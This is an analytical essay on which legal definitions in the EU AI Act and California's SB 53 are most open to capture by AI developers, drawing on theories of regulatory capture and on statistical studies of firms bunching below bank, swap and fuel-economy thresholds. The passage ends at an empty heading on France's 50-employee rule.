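# Which legal definitions in AI law are most open to capture by developers

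## What the four definitions decide and what counts as capture

Recent AI laws attach duties to categories of models, so the definition of each category determines which developers must comply. Four important categories in the European Union and the United States are the general-purpose model, the model with systemic risk, the frontier model and the open-source model. Lawmakers consult developers, who have a stake in the outcome, when writing these definitions. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms' influence shifts a rule toward their interests and away from its public purpose.

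The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. A company that trains such a model with 8 × 10^25 operations must therefore notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The company can contest the label, but it bears the burden of proof. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The same model is not a frontier model under that law, and a company with no model above that threshold, finished or under way, has no obligations under it.

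### What the laws measure

Both lines refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP here measures total operations, not operations per second.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two ways for a developer to estimate total training compute, C. For a large, dense language model, the first formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which the model trains). With one trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, C is roughly 8 × 10^25 operations. The second formula multiplies the number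 of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach: C = N × L × H × U. On the Commission's assumptions for the H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), 20,000 chips would need about three months to do the same work.

California and the EU count compute slightly differently. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a further 2 × 10^25 operations of that kind would bring the example model up to California's threshold. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes public synthetic data and safety testing. It also excludes the compute behind the parent model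 in distillation, where a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability but a low compute count.

Developers do these calculations themselves. The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9.5 × 10^24 has met that standard even if the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Accounting details like these can change who is covered without changing the threshold itself.

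Legislators still have reasons to use compute. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as easy to count and hard to fake. A company also plans its compute budget before training, so it can know its legal position early. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

### The four definitions

The **general-purpose model** is the widest category. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, it covers a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Models still in research or prototyping are excluded until release. The article sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines say it expects a model to be general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evidence can override this rule of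 thumb in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 operations doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, while one trained with fewer than 10^23 does if its abilities are unusually broad.

*Article 53* requires providers inside the category to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on provider duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

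**Systemic risk** covers the most capable models in that category. Article 3 ties it to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It also allows the Commission to designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and under Article 52 it may argue against the classification. The guidelines limit this option. Safeguards that the company has built or plans to build do not count as an argument, and the duties continue while the Commission decides.

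The definitions have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

**Frontier model** is the American term. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies it to a foundation model (California's near-equivalent of a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also publish and follow a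 framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

New York and Illinois now use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, instead defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, according to Rijo. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could meet that definition despite falling below the legal threshold, while a weak model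 trained with 2 × 10^26 might not meet it.

**Open source** status exempts the provider of a general-purpose model from Article 53's two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Many models that people call open have only open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters but the licence may restrict what users do with them. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or requires extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users, though it may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Models with systemic risk are also excluded, so the 8 × 10^25 model would get no exemption in the EU even if its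 owner released it openly. SB 53 has no exemption for open models of any size.

### How the texts are made

Most evidence about influence on these definitions comes from comparing drafts. In the EU, the Commission writes the proposal. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the elected Parliament then amend it separately, and each adopts its own position. Negotiators from the three institutions settle the differences in closed meetings known as trilogues. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act went through this process, and the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) records that the chapter on general-purpose models came in with the Council's and Parliament's changes. The public can read the proposal, the two positions and the final law, but the negotiations are much less documented.

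Comparing drafts of a law can show who changed its wording and in which direction, though the reasons need separate investigation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces a small example in the 2026 law that amended the AI Act. The Commission had proposed to allow certain data processing for detecting bias on grounds of "necessity". The Council and Parliament each raised this to "strict necessity", and the final law kept the stricter wording.

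The Commission can still shape how the Act applies after adoption. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A number such as 10^23 can therefore matter a great deal even though no legislature voted on it. The Commission can also adopt delegated acts, which change details of a law without reopening the whole. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot reword it. Article 51 directs the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts when technology makes that necessary.

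In an American state, a legislator introduces a bill, each of two chambers can amend it in committee and on the floor, and the governor signs or vetoes the result. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025. Its author revised it that summer to incorporate the findings of an expert report the governor had requested, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The lower chamber amended it again on 5 September, and the upper chamber accepted the changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor signed it on 29 September.

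The official analysis, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Such American records are easier to follow than trilogues, though a dated amendment may not show who requested it. After enactment, Californian officials have less freedom than the Commission. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider input from industry, academics and the open-source community, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

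### What counts as capture

Companies, charities, universities and foreign governments all lobby, and many of their requests fail. Capture differs from lobbying because it concerns the result rather than the request. It also differs from avoidance. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay out of SB 53 has exploited the threshold without having influenced where it was set.

Sound technical advice is hard to tell apart from capture, because developers know things that officials do not, such as how much compute a given kind of model takes. An official who accepts a correction because it is right improves the rule, even if the company that offered it saves money.

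A finding of capture therefore requires evidence that regulated firms asked for a change, that the text changed because they asked, and that the change harmed the rule's public purpose. Consultation replies and meeting registers can document the request, and successive drafts can document the change. The cause is much harder to show, since officials may have had their own reasons or may have heard the same request from someone with nothing to gain. Judging the harm requires a view of what the rule's purpose was, and people disagree about that.

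The Commission's figure of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models is a good test case. The Commission raised the figure from the one it had proposed after a public consultation in spring 2025. Developers were among those invited to comment, and a higher figure covers fewer models. Yet the Commission gives a technical reason in a footnote to its guidelines. Some of the small models behind the first figure came from academic groups and research non-profits and were trained only for research, so the Commission judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act was meant to cover.

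That reason is plausible, but the change may have narrowed coverage somewhat. A recital of the Act (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The guidelines' annex lists a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens that comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the new threshold. This does not establish capture, because we would still need proof that firms asked for the change and that their request led to it, and because the Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose if it is broad enough.

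A law's public purpose can include sparing some companies. One of SB 53's opening legislative findings is that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the $500 million revenue threshold serves that aim. Someone who thinks the law's only purpose is to prevent catastrophes will see a gap, and the findings partly support that view, since they recognize a possible future catastrophic risk from smaller companies' models. A badly placed threshold does not prove capture by itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that shaped SB 53, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

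Capture can loosen a rule, which is the familiar kind, or raise a barrier to competitors. An established company with a compliance department may welcome duties that a smaller rival struggles to afford (the next section covers the theory). A company planning a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations gains if lawmakers set the threshold at 10^26 instead of 10^25. A company already well past 10^26 is covered either way, and might prefer the lower threshold because it also covers the competitor. Developers also have different interests in the lighter duties for open-source models. Those that publish their weights want generous conditions, while those that sell access to closed models have little reason to defend them.

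Even inaction can be read both ways. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Tens more models were about to cross the threshold, so the delay brought in newcomers that a higher one would have spared. This would be a candidate for the barrier-raising kind of capture if established developers had pressed for it, but not if officials were slow or wanted to keep the rules predictable. To distinguish these cases, evidence has to show which companies asked for which threshold, not just that "industry" wanted something.

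## What theory predicts about rules, standards and thresholds

Long before any government regulated AI models, economists and lawyers had theories of how firms influence regulation. These theories suggest which definitions developers will try hardest to shape, and at what stage.

### Why industries get the rules they want

The best-known theory comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the state's unique power to compel. An industry can profit from this power by obtaining subsidies, keeping out new competitors, weakening substitutes for its product, or getting the state to fix prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer protection from new competitors over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

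Stigler argued that industries win such favours, even though the public loses more than the industry gains, because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. Suppose a regulation gives five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million people $2 each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but each company would still spend a few million dollars to get the regulation, while hardly anyone would study it for an evening to save $2. Politicians respond to this difference because parties need votes and money, and an industry that loses a favour will put both behind a rival candidate. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

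One of his examples concerns a legal category. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations to 7,000-pound loads, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it visits. The distinction makes sense as protection for the railways, since only trucks running between stations competed with them.

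Stigler also described conditions that limit an industry's influence over its regulation. Customers who are few and organised will resist regulation that favours the industry. Veterinarians, for example, sell mainly to livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%.

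His statistical evidence was mixed. Truck weight limits varied across states roughly as he expected, but more than half of the estimated effects in his study of occupational licensing were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". The theory is a good source of hypotheses about AI law, but it can't show that any particular definition was captured.

### How much proof a charge of capture needs

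Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject Stigler's view that researchers could work out a law's purpose from who gained by it. Every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some. To establish capture, they ask for an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry, not just a motive, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

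This is close to the test in the previous section, except that it requires intent and doesn't require the industry to be the only cause. The test is still very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss's best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business and, by Stigler's account, had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, they consider proof of the industry's role elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, an essay on their book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. Engstrom (2013) argues that supporters of virtually any policy can present it as serving the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently more common.

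They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has made a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. A compute threshold that is somewhat too high could therefore be evidence of weak capture in a law that is still worth having.

Officials' dependence on firms for information makes intent harder to establish. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied the US Environmental Protection Agency. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed regulation, and anyone may send as much as they like. A well-funded industry can supply so much technical detail that other groups no longer have the resources to follow the debate, which Wagner calls information capture. Staff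 also have good reasons to approach companies before publishing a proposal, because they need to know how the industry works and a technical error could lose them a lawsuit. One official said that an agency relying on textbooks alone would write "rules that are ridiculous".

Wagner reports a preliminary study of air-pollution rules in which the agency recorded more than a hundred times as many contacts with industry as with public interest groups before it proposed the rules. Industry then sent more than three quarters of the formal comments.

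Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. By Carpenter and Moss's test, a regulation skewed unintentionally is not captured. In AI, an official who relies on a developer's estimate of training compute may write a poor definition without anyone having planned it. Carpenter and Moss would look for a company that meant to cause the error, while Wagner would look at whether officials had any other source of information.

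Part of Wagner's mechanism applies poorly to AI law, because a state legislature has no duty to consider every comment and the European Commission's guidelines are not binding rules. Government's dependence on regulated firms for information still applies, since developers hold the records of their own training runs.

### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or agency decides afterwards what it required in each case. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers must do the research in advance, but it is cheaper for people to follow. This makes rules more attractive when the same situation arises often. There are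 few frontier models, which weakens the argument for a fixed numerical threshold, although companies still value early certainty.

Kaplow separates whether a law is a rule or a standard from whether it is simple or complex, so a list of twenty criteria written in advance is still a rule. Rules tend to cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" test is a standard, but the Act adds a rule-like presumption at 10^25 operations. The test for a general-purpose model is also a standard, and the Commission's figure of 10^23 is guidance on how to apply it. The open source exemption began as a fairly general description of a free and open licence. The guidelines then made it more like a rule by listing terms that disqualify a licence.

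Developers facing a rule have reason to fight over the number before lawmakers adopt it, and then to adjust their models or their accounting to stay on the favourable side. The fight over the number is fairly public, since anyone can see that 10^26 is ten times 10^25. With a standard, companies have less to gain from influencing the original wording, because it leaves so much open. They have more to gain later, when officials write guidance, choose which cases to pursue and hear objections. These later decisions are numerous and technical, and Wagner expects the best-resourced participants to dominate in such conditions.

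### Why a sharp line changes behaviour

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is 5% above California's threshold. Suppose also that complying would cost it $2 million, however far above the line the model is. (All the dollar figures here are invented.) The company could instead train a slightly smaller model. It will already have added compute until the last addition barely paid for itself, so a small cut costs it very little, and larger cuts cost disproportionately more. A simple formula with this property is:

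Loss from shrinking the model = $20,000 × d²

Here d is the planned distance above the line, in percent. At d = 5 the loss is $500,000, so shrinking the model saves the company $1.5 million overall. At d = 15 the loss is $4.5 million, so the company would rather comply. The two costs are equal at d = 10. If every company faced these costs, none would train a model between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and models would cluster at or just below the line. The next section describes research that has looked for such clusters around older legal thresholds.

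In general, a company shrinks its model when d is less than the square root of K/a, where K is the compliance cost and a is the $20,000 in the formula. Raising the compliance cost to $8 million would widen the empty band from 10% to 20%.

The same arithmetic shows who gains from moving the line. Suppose legislators raise it to 1.2 × 10^26. The company at 5% above would gain only $500,000, because it could already avoid the duties for that amount. The company at 15% above would gain the full $2 million. A company planning 5 × 10^26 would gain nothing. The strongest demand for a higher number should therefore come from companies too far above the line for avoidance to be worthwhile, but close enough that a plausible change would exempt them.

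Two features of the actual laws change this prediction. Under SB 53, a company with one frontier model already has most of the duties, and another model adds little more than a transparency report, so the incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for companies that would be crossing it for the first time. Changing the calculation may also be cheaper than changing the model. Under the EU's counting method, for example, a company could use distillation to stay below the threshold while giving up less performance than the formula implies.

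### Loose rules or high barriers

Stigler's theory is ambiguous about whether large AI companies will seek loose rules that save them money or strict rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

Dickinson (2026) argues for strict rules in *Law Proofing the Future*. Large technology companies have money and expertise that legislators lack, and they can present their own internal practices as the responsible standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet it. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators rushed through to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. An early draft defined "personal information" so broadly that it threatened many small advertising companies, yet it left dominant platforms room to argue that the law didn't cover their practices.

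The example only partly supports the argument. The technology companies were shaping a law forced on them by a ballot initiative that a wealthy property developer had funded. Dickinson also says that the lobbyists' wording softened the law, which fits the rival theory. Large companies can absorb the costs more easily, which is a reason to suspect them, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the companies sought this advantage.

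A barrier also works only if the definition covers small rivals. SB 53 mostly does not meet this condition, because its compute and revenue thresholds exempt small companies from most or all of the duties. This resembles the favourable treatment of small refineries in Stigler's data. A barrier could still appear as a threshold ages, because, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a line drawn at today's frontier will later cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Large companies would not have to lobby for this, since they could just decline to support an update to the threshold.

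The argument that firms will seek loose rules starts from the difficulty of cooperation. Carpenter and Moss think that firms can unite more easily behind lower costs, which help all of them, than behind a barrier that hurts some of them. Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory protection from competitors in recent decades, but cites only a law review article about how Amazon grew within existing antitrust law. That is weak evidence about AI developers, who have only recently faced laws written specifically for them. The assumption of a common interest also fails for the open source exemption, which divides open and closed developers.

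Ball expects pressure from outside the AI industry too. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies may want to slow a technology that threatens their income. They could be the organised opposition that Stigler thought could block an industry, or they could shape the rules to serve their own interests.

Dickinson uses the risk of capture to argue for courts applying existing law, and Ball uses it to argue for competing private bodies that certify developers. Carpenter and Moss warn against moving quickly from suspecting capture to abandoning regulation.

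If developers mainly want loose rules, large and small companies should make similar requests, but if large developers want barriers to entry, they should defend low thresholds that smaller companies oppose.

### Four questions for judging a definition

The theories suggest four questions to ask about any definition. Wagner's work on information suggests asking who decides whether a model is covered, and Stigler's account of inattentive voters suggests asking whether an outsider can easily check that decision. The threshold example shows why we should ask how much is at stake at the line. Kaplow's distinction raises the question of who may change the definition later, since each power to revise it gives companies another chance to press their case.

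| Definition | Who decides whether a model is covered? | Can an outsider check? | What is at stake at the line? | Who can most easily change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The developer first, then the Commission | Abilities yes, compute hardly | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | The Commission, through guidelines |
| Systemic risk | The developer counts and notifies; the Commission can designate | Hardly, since compute records are private | Risk testing, incident reports, security | The Commission, through guidelines and delegated acts |
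| Frontier model | The developer | Compute hardly, revenue often | Light duties, and heavier ones above $500 million in revenue | The state legislature |
| Open source | The developer, through its choice of licence | Yes, the licence and weights are public | Two documentation duties and an EU representative | The Commission, through guidelines |

These answers make systemic risk the definition most open to capture, because its duties are heavy, the compute figure used for classification is private, and the Commission can change much of the detail without new legislation. Developers will probably try hardest to influence what counts as compute, how to contest a classification and when the threshold rises. This prediction would be wrong if the final guidance repeatedly went against developers' requests, or if governments and independent experts shaped it more than companies did.

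The general-purpose category should attract less pressure because its duties cost less to meet. While the AI Act was in draft, companies had more reason to fight over whether the category should carry duties than over its exact wording. After adoption, pressure should appear mainly in the guidelines. It would be surprising to find models clustered just below 10^23 training operations, since that number is only indicative.

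For the definition of "frontier model", the theory predicts that companies will fight over the numerical thresholds while the bill is before the legislature and have little opportunity for capture afterwards. The remaining weaknesses should be that developers can avoid the thresholds and that the thresholds will become outdated. Evidence that companies showed no interest in the thresholds during drafting, or that officials substantially changed the law's coverage after enactment, would count against this prediction.

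The open source exemption should be the least open to capture, because it gives developers little relief and anyone can compare a licence with the exemption's conditions. Companies should rarely claim it without justification, or should correct such claims quickly. If audits instead found many false claims that had lasted for years, a checkable definition would offer little protection unless someone had the job of checking it.

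## Statistical studies of older legal lines: banks, derivatives, cars and company size

AI laws are too new to provide long-term evidence of how developers respond to their definitions. Banks, swap dealers, carmakers and French employers have faced legal lines for much longer, and economists and regulators have measured their responses. Some firms adjusted to fit the lines, and others asked for different ones.

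### How bunching reveals avoidance

If size had no legal consequences, the number of American banks would fall smoothly as size increased. If a law imposes costs at $10 billion in assets, some banks that would have grown slightly larger stay below that threshold, creating a hump in the distribution just below it and a dip just above it. Economists call the hump bunching. They measure it by estimating the smooth curve and counting how many more banks sit just below the threshold than the curve predicts.

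A hump could also appear because managers like round numbers. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, checked for this in about 40,000 quarterly records of American banks. They found humps at $10 billion and $50 billion, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new duties. They found none at those sizes before the Act, and none afterwards at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are round numbers with no legal meaning.

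The hump also reveals what the law costs. Some bank is just large enough that shrinking to the line and complying with the law would hurt it equally. If r is that bank's natural size divided by the threshold, then in the economists' model:

Cost of the law, as a share of annual profit = 1 − (1 + ln r) / r

Alvero and colleagues estimated a cost of 0.41% of profit at the $10 billion line. At that cost, a bank that would naturally have about $11 billion in assets is indifferent between staying below the line and crossing it. Putting r = 1.1 into the formula gives a similar cost, 0.43%. Doubling the gap between natural size and the line from 10% to 20% more than triples the implied cost, much as in the previous section's invented example.

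Bunching at a legal threshold gives an estimate of what firms would gain from moving it, without relying on the industry's own figures, but it can't show who chose the threshold.

### Banks and the $50 billion line

Dodd-Frank, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, required banks with $50 billion or more in assets to meet stricter capital and liquidity rules, undergo stress tests and file plans for winding themselves down in an orderly way. That threshold had no firm scientific basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains that banks differ only slightly in size from the banks ranked next to them, so no size marks the point at which a bank becomes dangerous to the financial system. Regulators score the largest global banks on 12 indicators, and even those scores produce no obvious cut-off.

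The law did change banks' behaviour. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and lending more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates. The costs that drove this were fairly small. Alvero and colleagues put the extra cost of crossing $50 billion in assets at 0.11% of profit, on top of the 0.41% at $10 billion. For a bank with $50 billion, the total is $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own survey estimates were usually much higher, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflated them to win relief.

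Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology start-ups and their investors, made an unusually well-documented attempt to move the legal threshold. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, sent a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Lever, an investigative news outlet, Becker expected the bank to reach $50 billion soon and asked for a threshold of $250 billion, citing the "low risk profile of our activities and business model". The bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next three years. In May 2015 it announced that 62 mid-size and regional banks had written in support of a bill by the committee's chairman (*Sixty-Two Mid-Size and Regional Banks Write in Support of Shelby Systemic Risk*, 2015).

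Silicon Valley Bank's lobbying spending fits Stigler's account of concentrated gains. By Alvero and colleagues' figures, the $50 billion threshold alone would cost a bank of that size about $900,000 a year, more than Silicon Valley Bank spent on federal lobbying in three years. The bank also fits the prediction that the firms seeking a higher threshold are those for which avoiding it isn't worthwhile. Shrinking to stay under $50 billion was profitable only for banks whose natural size was below about $52 billion, and Silicon Valley Bank was growing fast.

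People outside the industry also criticised the threshold. In the record of the Senate Banking Committee's 2015 hearing, Mark Olson, who co-chaired a task force at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, called any threshold inherently arbitrary. He wanted to index the figures to the size of the economy or the banking industry, because a fixed line covers more small banks every year. Another witness replied that Dodd-Frank already let the Federal Reserve apply lighter rules to banks just above $50 billion, and that the Fed was doing so.

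In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, the figure Becker had requested, with the votes of 50 Republican and 17 Democratic senators. Congress also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve wrote a "tailoring" rule that sorted large banks into four categories. Silicon Valley Bank later fell into the category with the lightest rules. It held $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

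The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure compared the rules that applied to the bank with the old ones. One of the old rules required a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank would have met about 91% of that requirement in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion that would have grown to about $14 billion by February. The old rules would also have made the bank count its unrealised losses on some bonds against its capital, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

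The full 30-day liquidity requirement had never depended on the $50 billion line, though most accounts trace all this to that line. Before 2019 the requirement applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank would have met the foreign exposure test from 2020, but regulators dropped that test when they wrote the new categories. Raising the $50 billion line mainly delayed supervision. Under the old rules, the bank would have had its first Federal Reserve stress test in 2020 instead of 2024. So much of the relief came from technical rulemaking after Congress voted, a stage at which, based on Wagner's work, we would expect well-resourced firms to have the advantage.

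The harm done by the changes is harder to judge. The reviewers acknowledged that Silicon Valley Bank might have kept its size and foreign business below the old limits if they had stayed in place. It might also have managed its cash differently. The reviewers concluded that tougher rules might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The economist Kupiec (2023) testified to the Senate that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure, because the Federal Reserve already had the power to make the bank reduce its risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports a similar argument, that ordinary supervision should have caught the problems.

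This is a plausible case of weak capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, and probably nothing stronger. Becker's request is on record, and the law adopted the number he asked for. But dozens of other banks also wanted the change, people with no stake in the outcome had criticized the old threshold, and nobody can isolate the effect of Becker's letter.

*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study covering 2016 to 2023, found that the bunching of banks below $50 billion shrank after that threshold was removed, and that new bunching formed below $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds despite the added duties. In June 2026 two bank associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise the 2019 thresholds and index them automatically, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Olson had recommended indexing on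 public-interest grounds, so the associations' motive is hard to infer from the content of their request.

### The swap dealer exemption

Dodd-Frank also regulated swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate or the price of oil. Firms that deal in swaps must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) unless their dealing is minor. The CFTC measured the amount of dealing by notional amount, the face value on which the parties calculate their payments.

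It originally set the exemption at $3 billion of dealing over 12 months, with a temporary limit of $8 billion while the market adjusted. The $3 billion limit was due to apply from the end of 2017. The CFTC postponed this twice, the second time to the end of 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC adopts $8 billion threshold for swap dealer de minimis exception* (2018). In November 2018 it made the $8 billion limit permanent, so the lower limit never took effect.

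Firms dealing between $3 billion and $8 billion a year plainly gained, and the CFTC's repeated delays before giving up the lower line look like capture. Its reasons suggest otherwise. Its analysis found that the $8 billion line already covered about 98% of swap transactions and that the lower line would add little, according to Mondaq's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer*. Officials also feared that a lower line would make swaps harder to trade. The vote was unanimous, and Berkovitz (2018) supported the change because of the "extensive data analysis" behind it, according to *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception*. The CFTC also kept a far lower limit of $25 million for dealing with "special entities" such as public agencies, municipalities and some employee benefit plans, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC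 Permanently Sets the Swap Dealer De Minimis Threshold at $8 Billion* (2018).

The 98% figure counts transactions, so it is a poor guide to how many dealers were exempt. But outsiders could try to refute it, and no comparable claim supported Becker's request for a $250 billion threshold. On this evidence, the exemption is a weaker case for capture than the bank threshold, although the industry got what it wanted both times.

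### Heavier cars and the light-truck category

Carmakers found another way around a legal line, by changing the product. Japan set fuel economy targets that dropped in steps as cars got heavier. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that cars under 1,200 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres on a litre of fuel and all others must travel 16. A car that weighs 1,190 kilograms and travels 17 fails. Its maker could make it pass by improving the engine or by adding ten kilograms.

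Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for cars clustered just above the weight steps, using ten years of data that spanned two changes of the rules. They also compared cars sold before and after the government began offering an incentive for beating the target. In an early draft, they reported that 10% of vehicles bunched at the steps. Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to others, and they estimated the damage at $1,500 per affected car and $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 cars. Those dollar figures are rough because they depend on how one values the harm.

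This is evidence that carmakers avoided the rule, but it doesn't show whether they helped to draw the steps. Officials used weight only to adjust the fuel-economy target, and carmakers changed weight or fuel economy, whichever was cheaper to change. Training compute is a similar stand-in for what a model can do, and developers could use distillation to stay under a compute threshold, much as carmakers added ten kilograms to get an easier target.

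American fuel economy law had a similar problem with a category rather than a number. For decades it set easier targets for "light trucks" than for cars, and the category included many minivans and sport utility vehicles that families drove as cars. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small family car, counted as a truck because owners could remove the rear seats to leave a flat cargo floor. Chrysler met the definition as officials had written it, so better measurement would not have solved the problem.

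### The French 50-employee line

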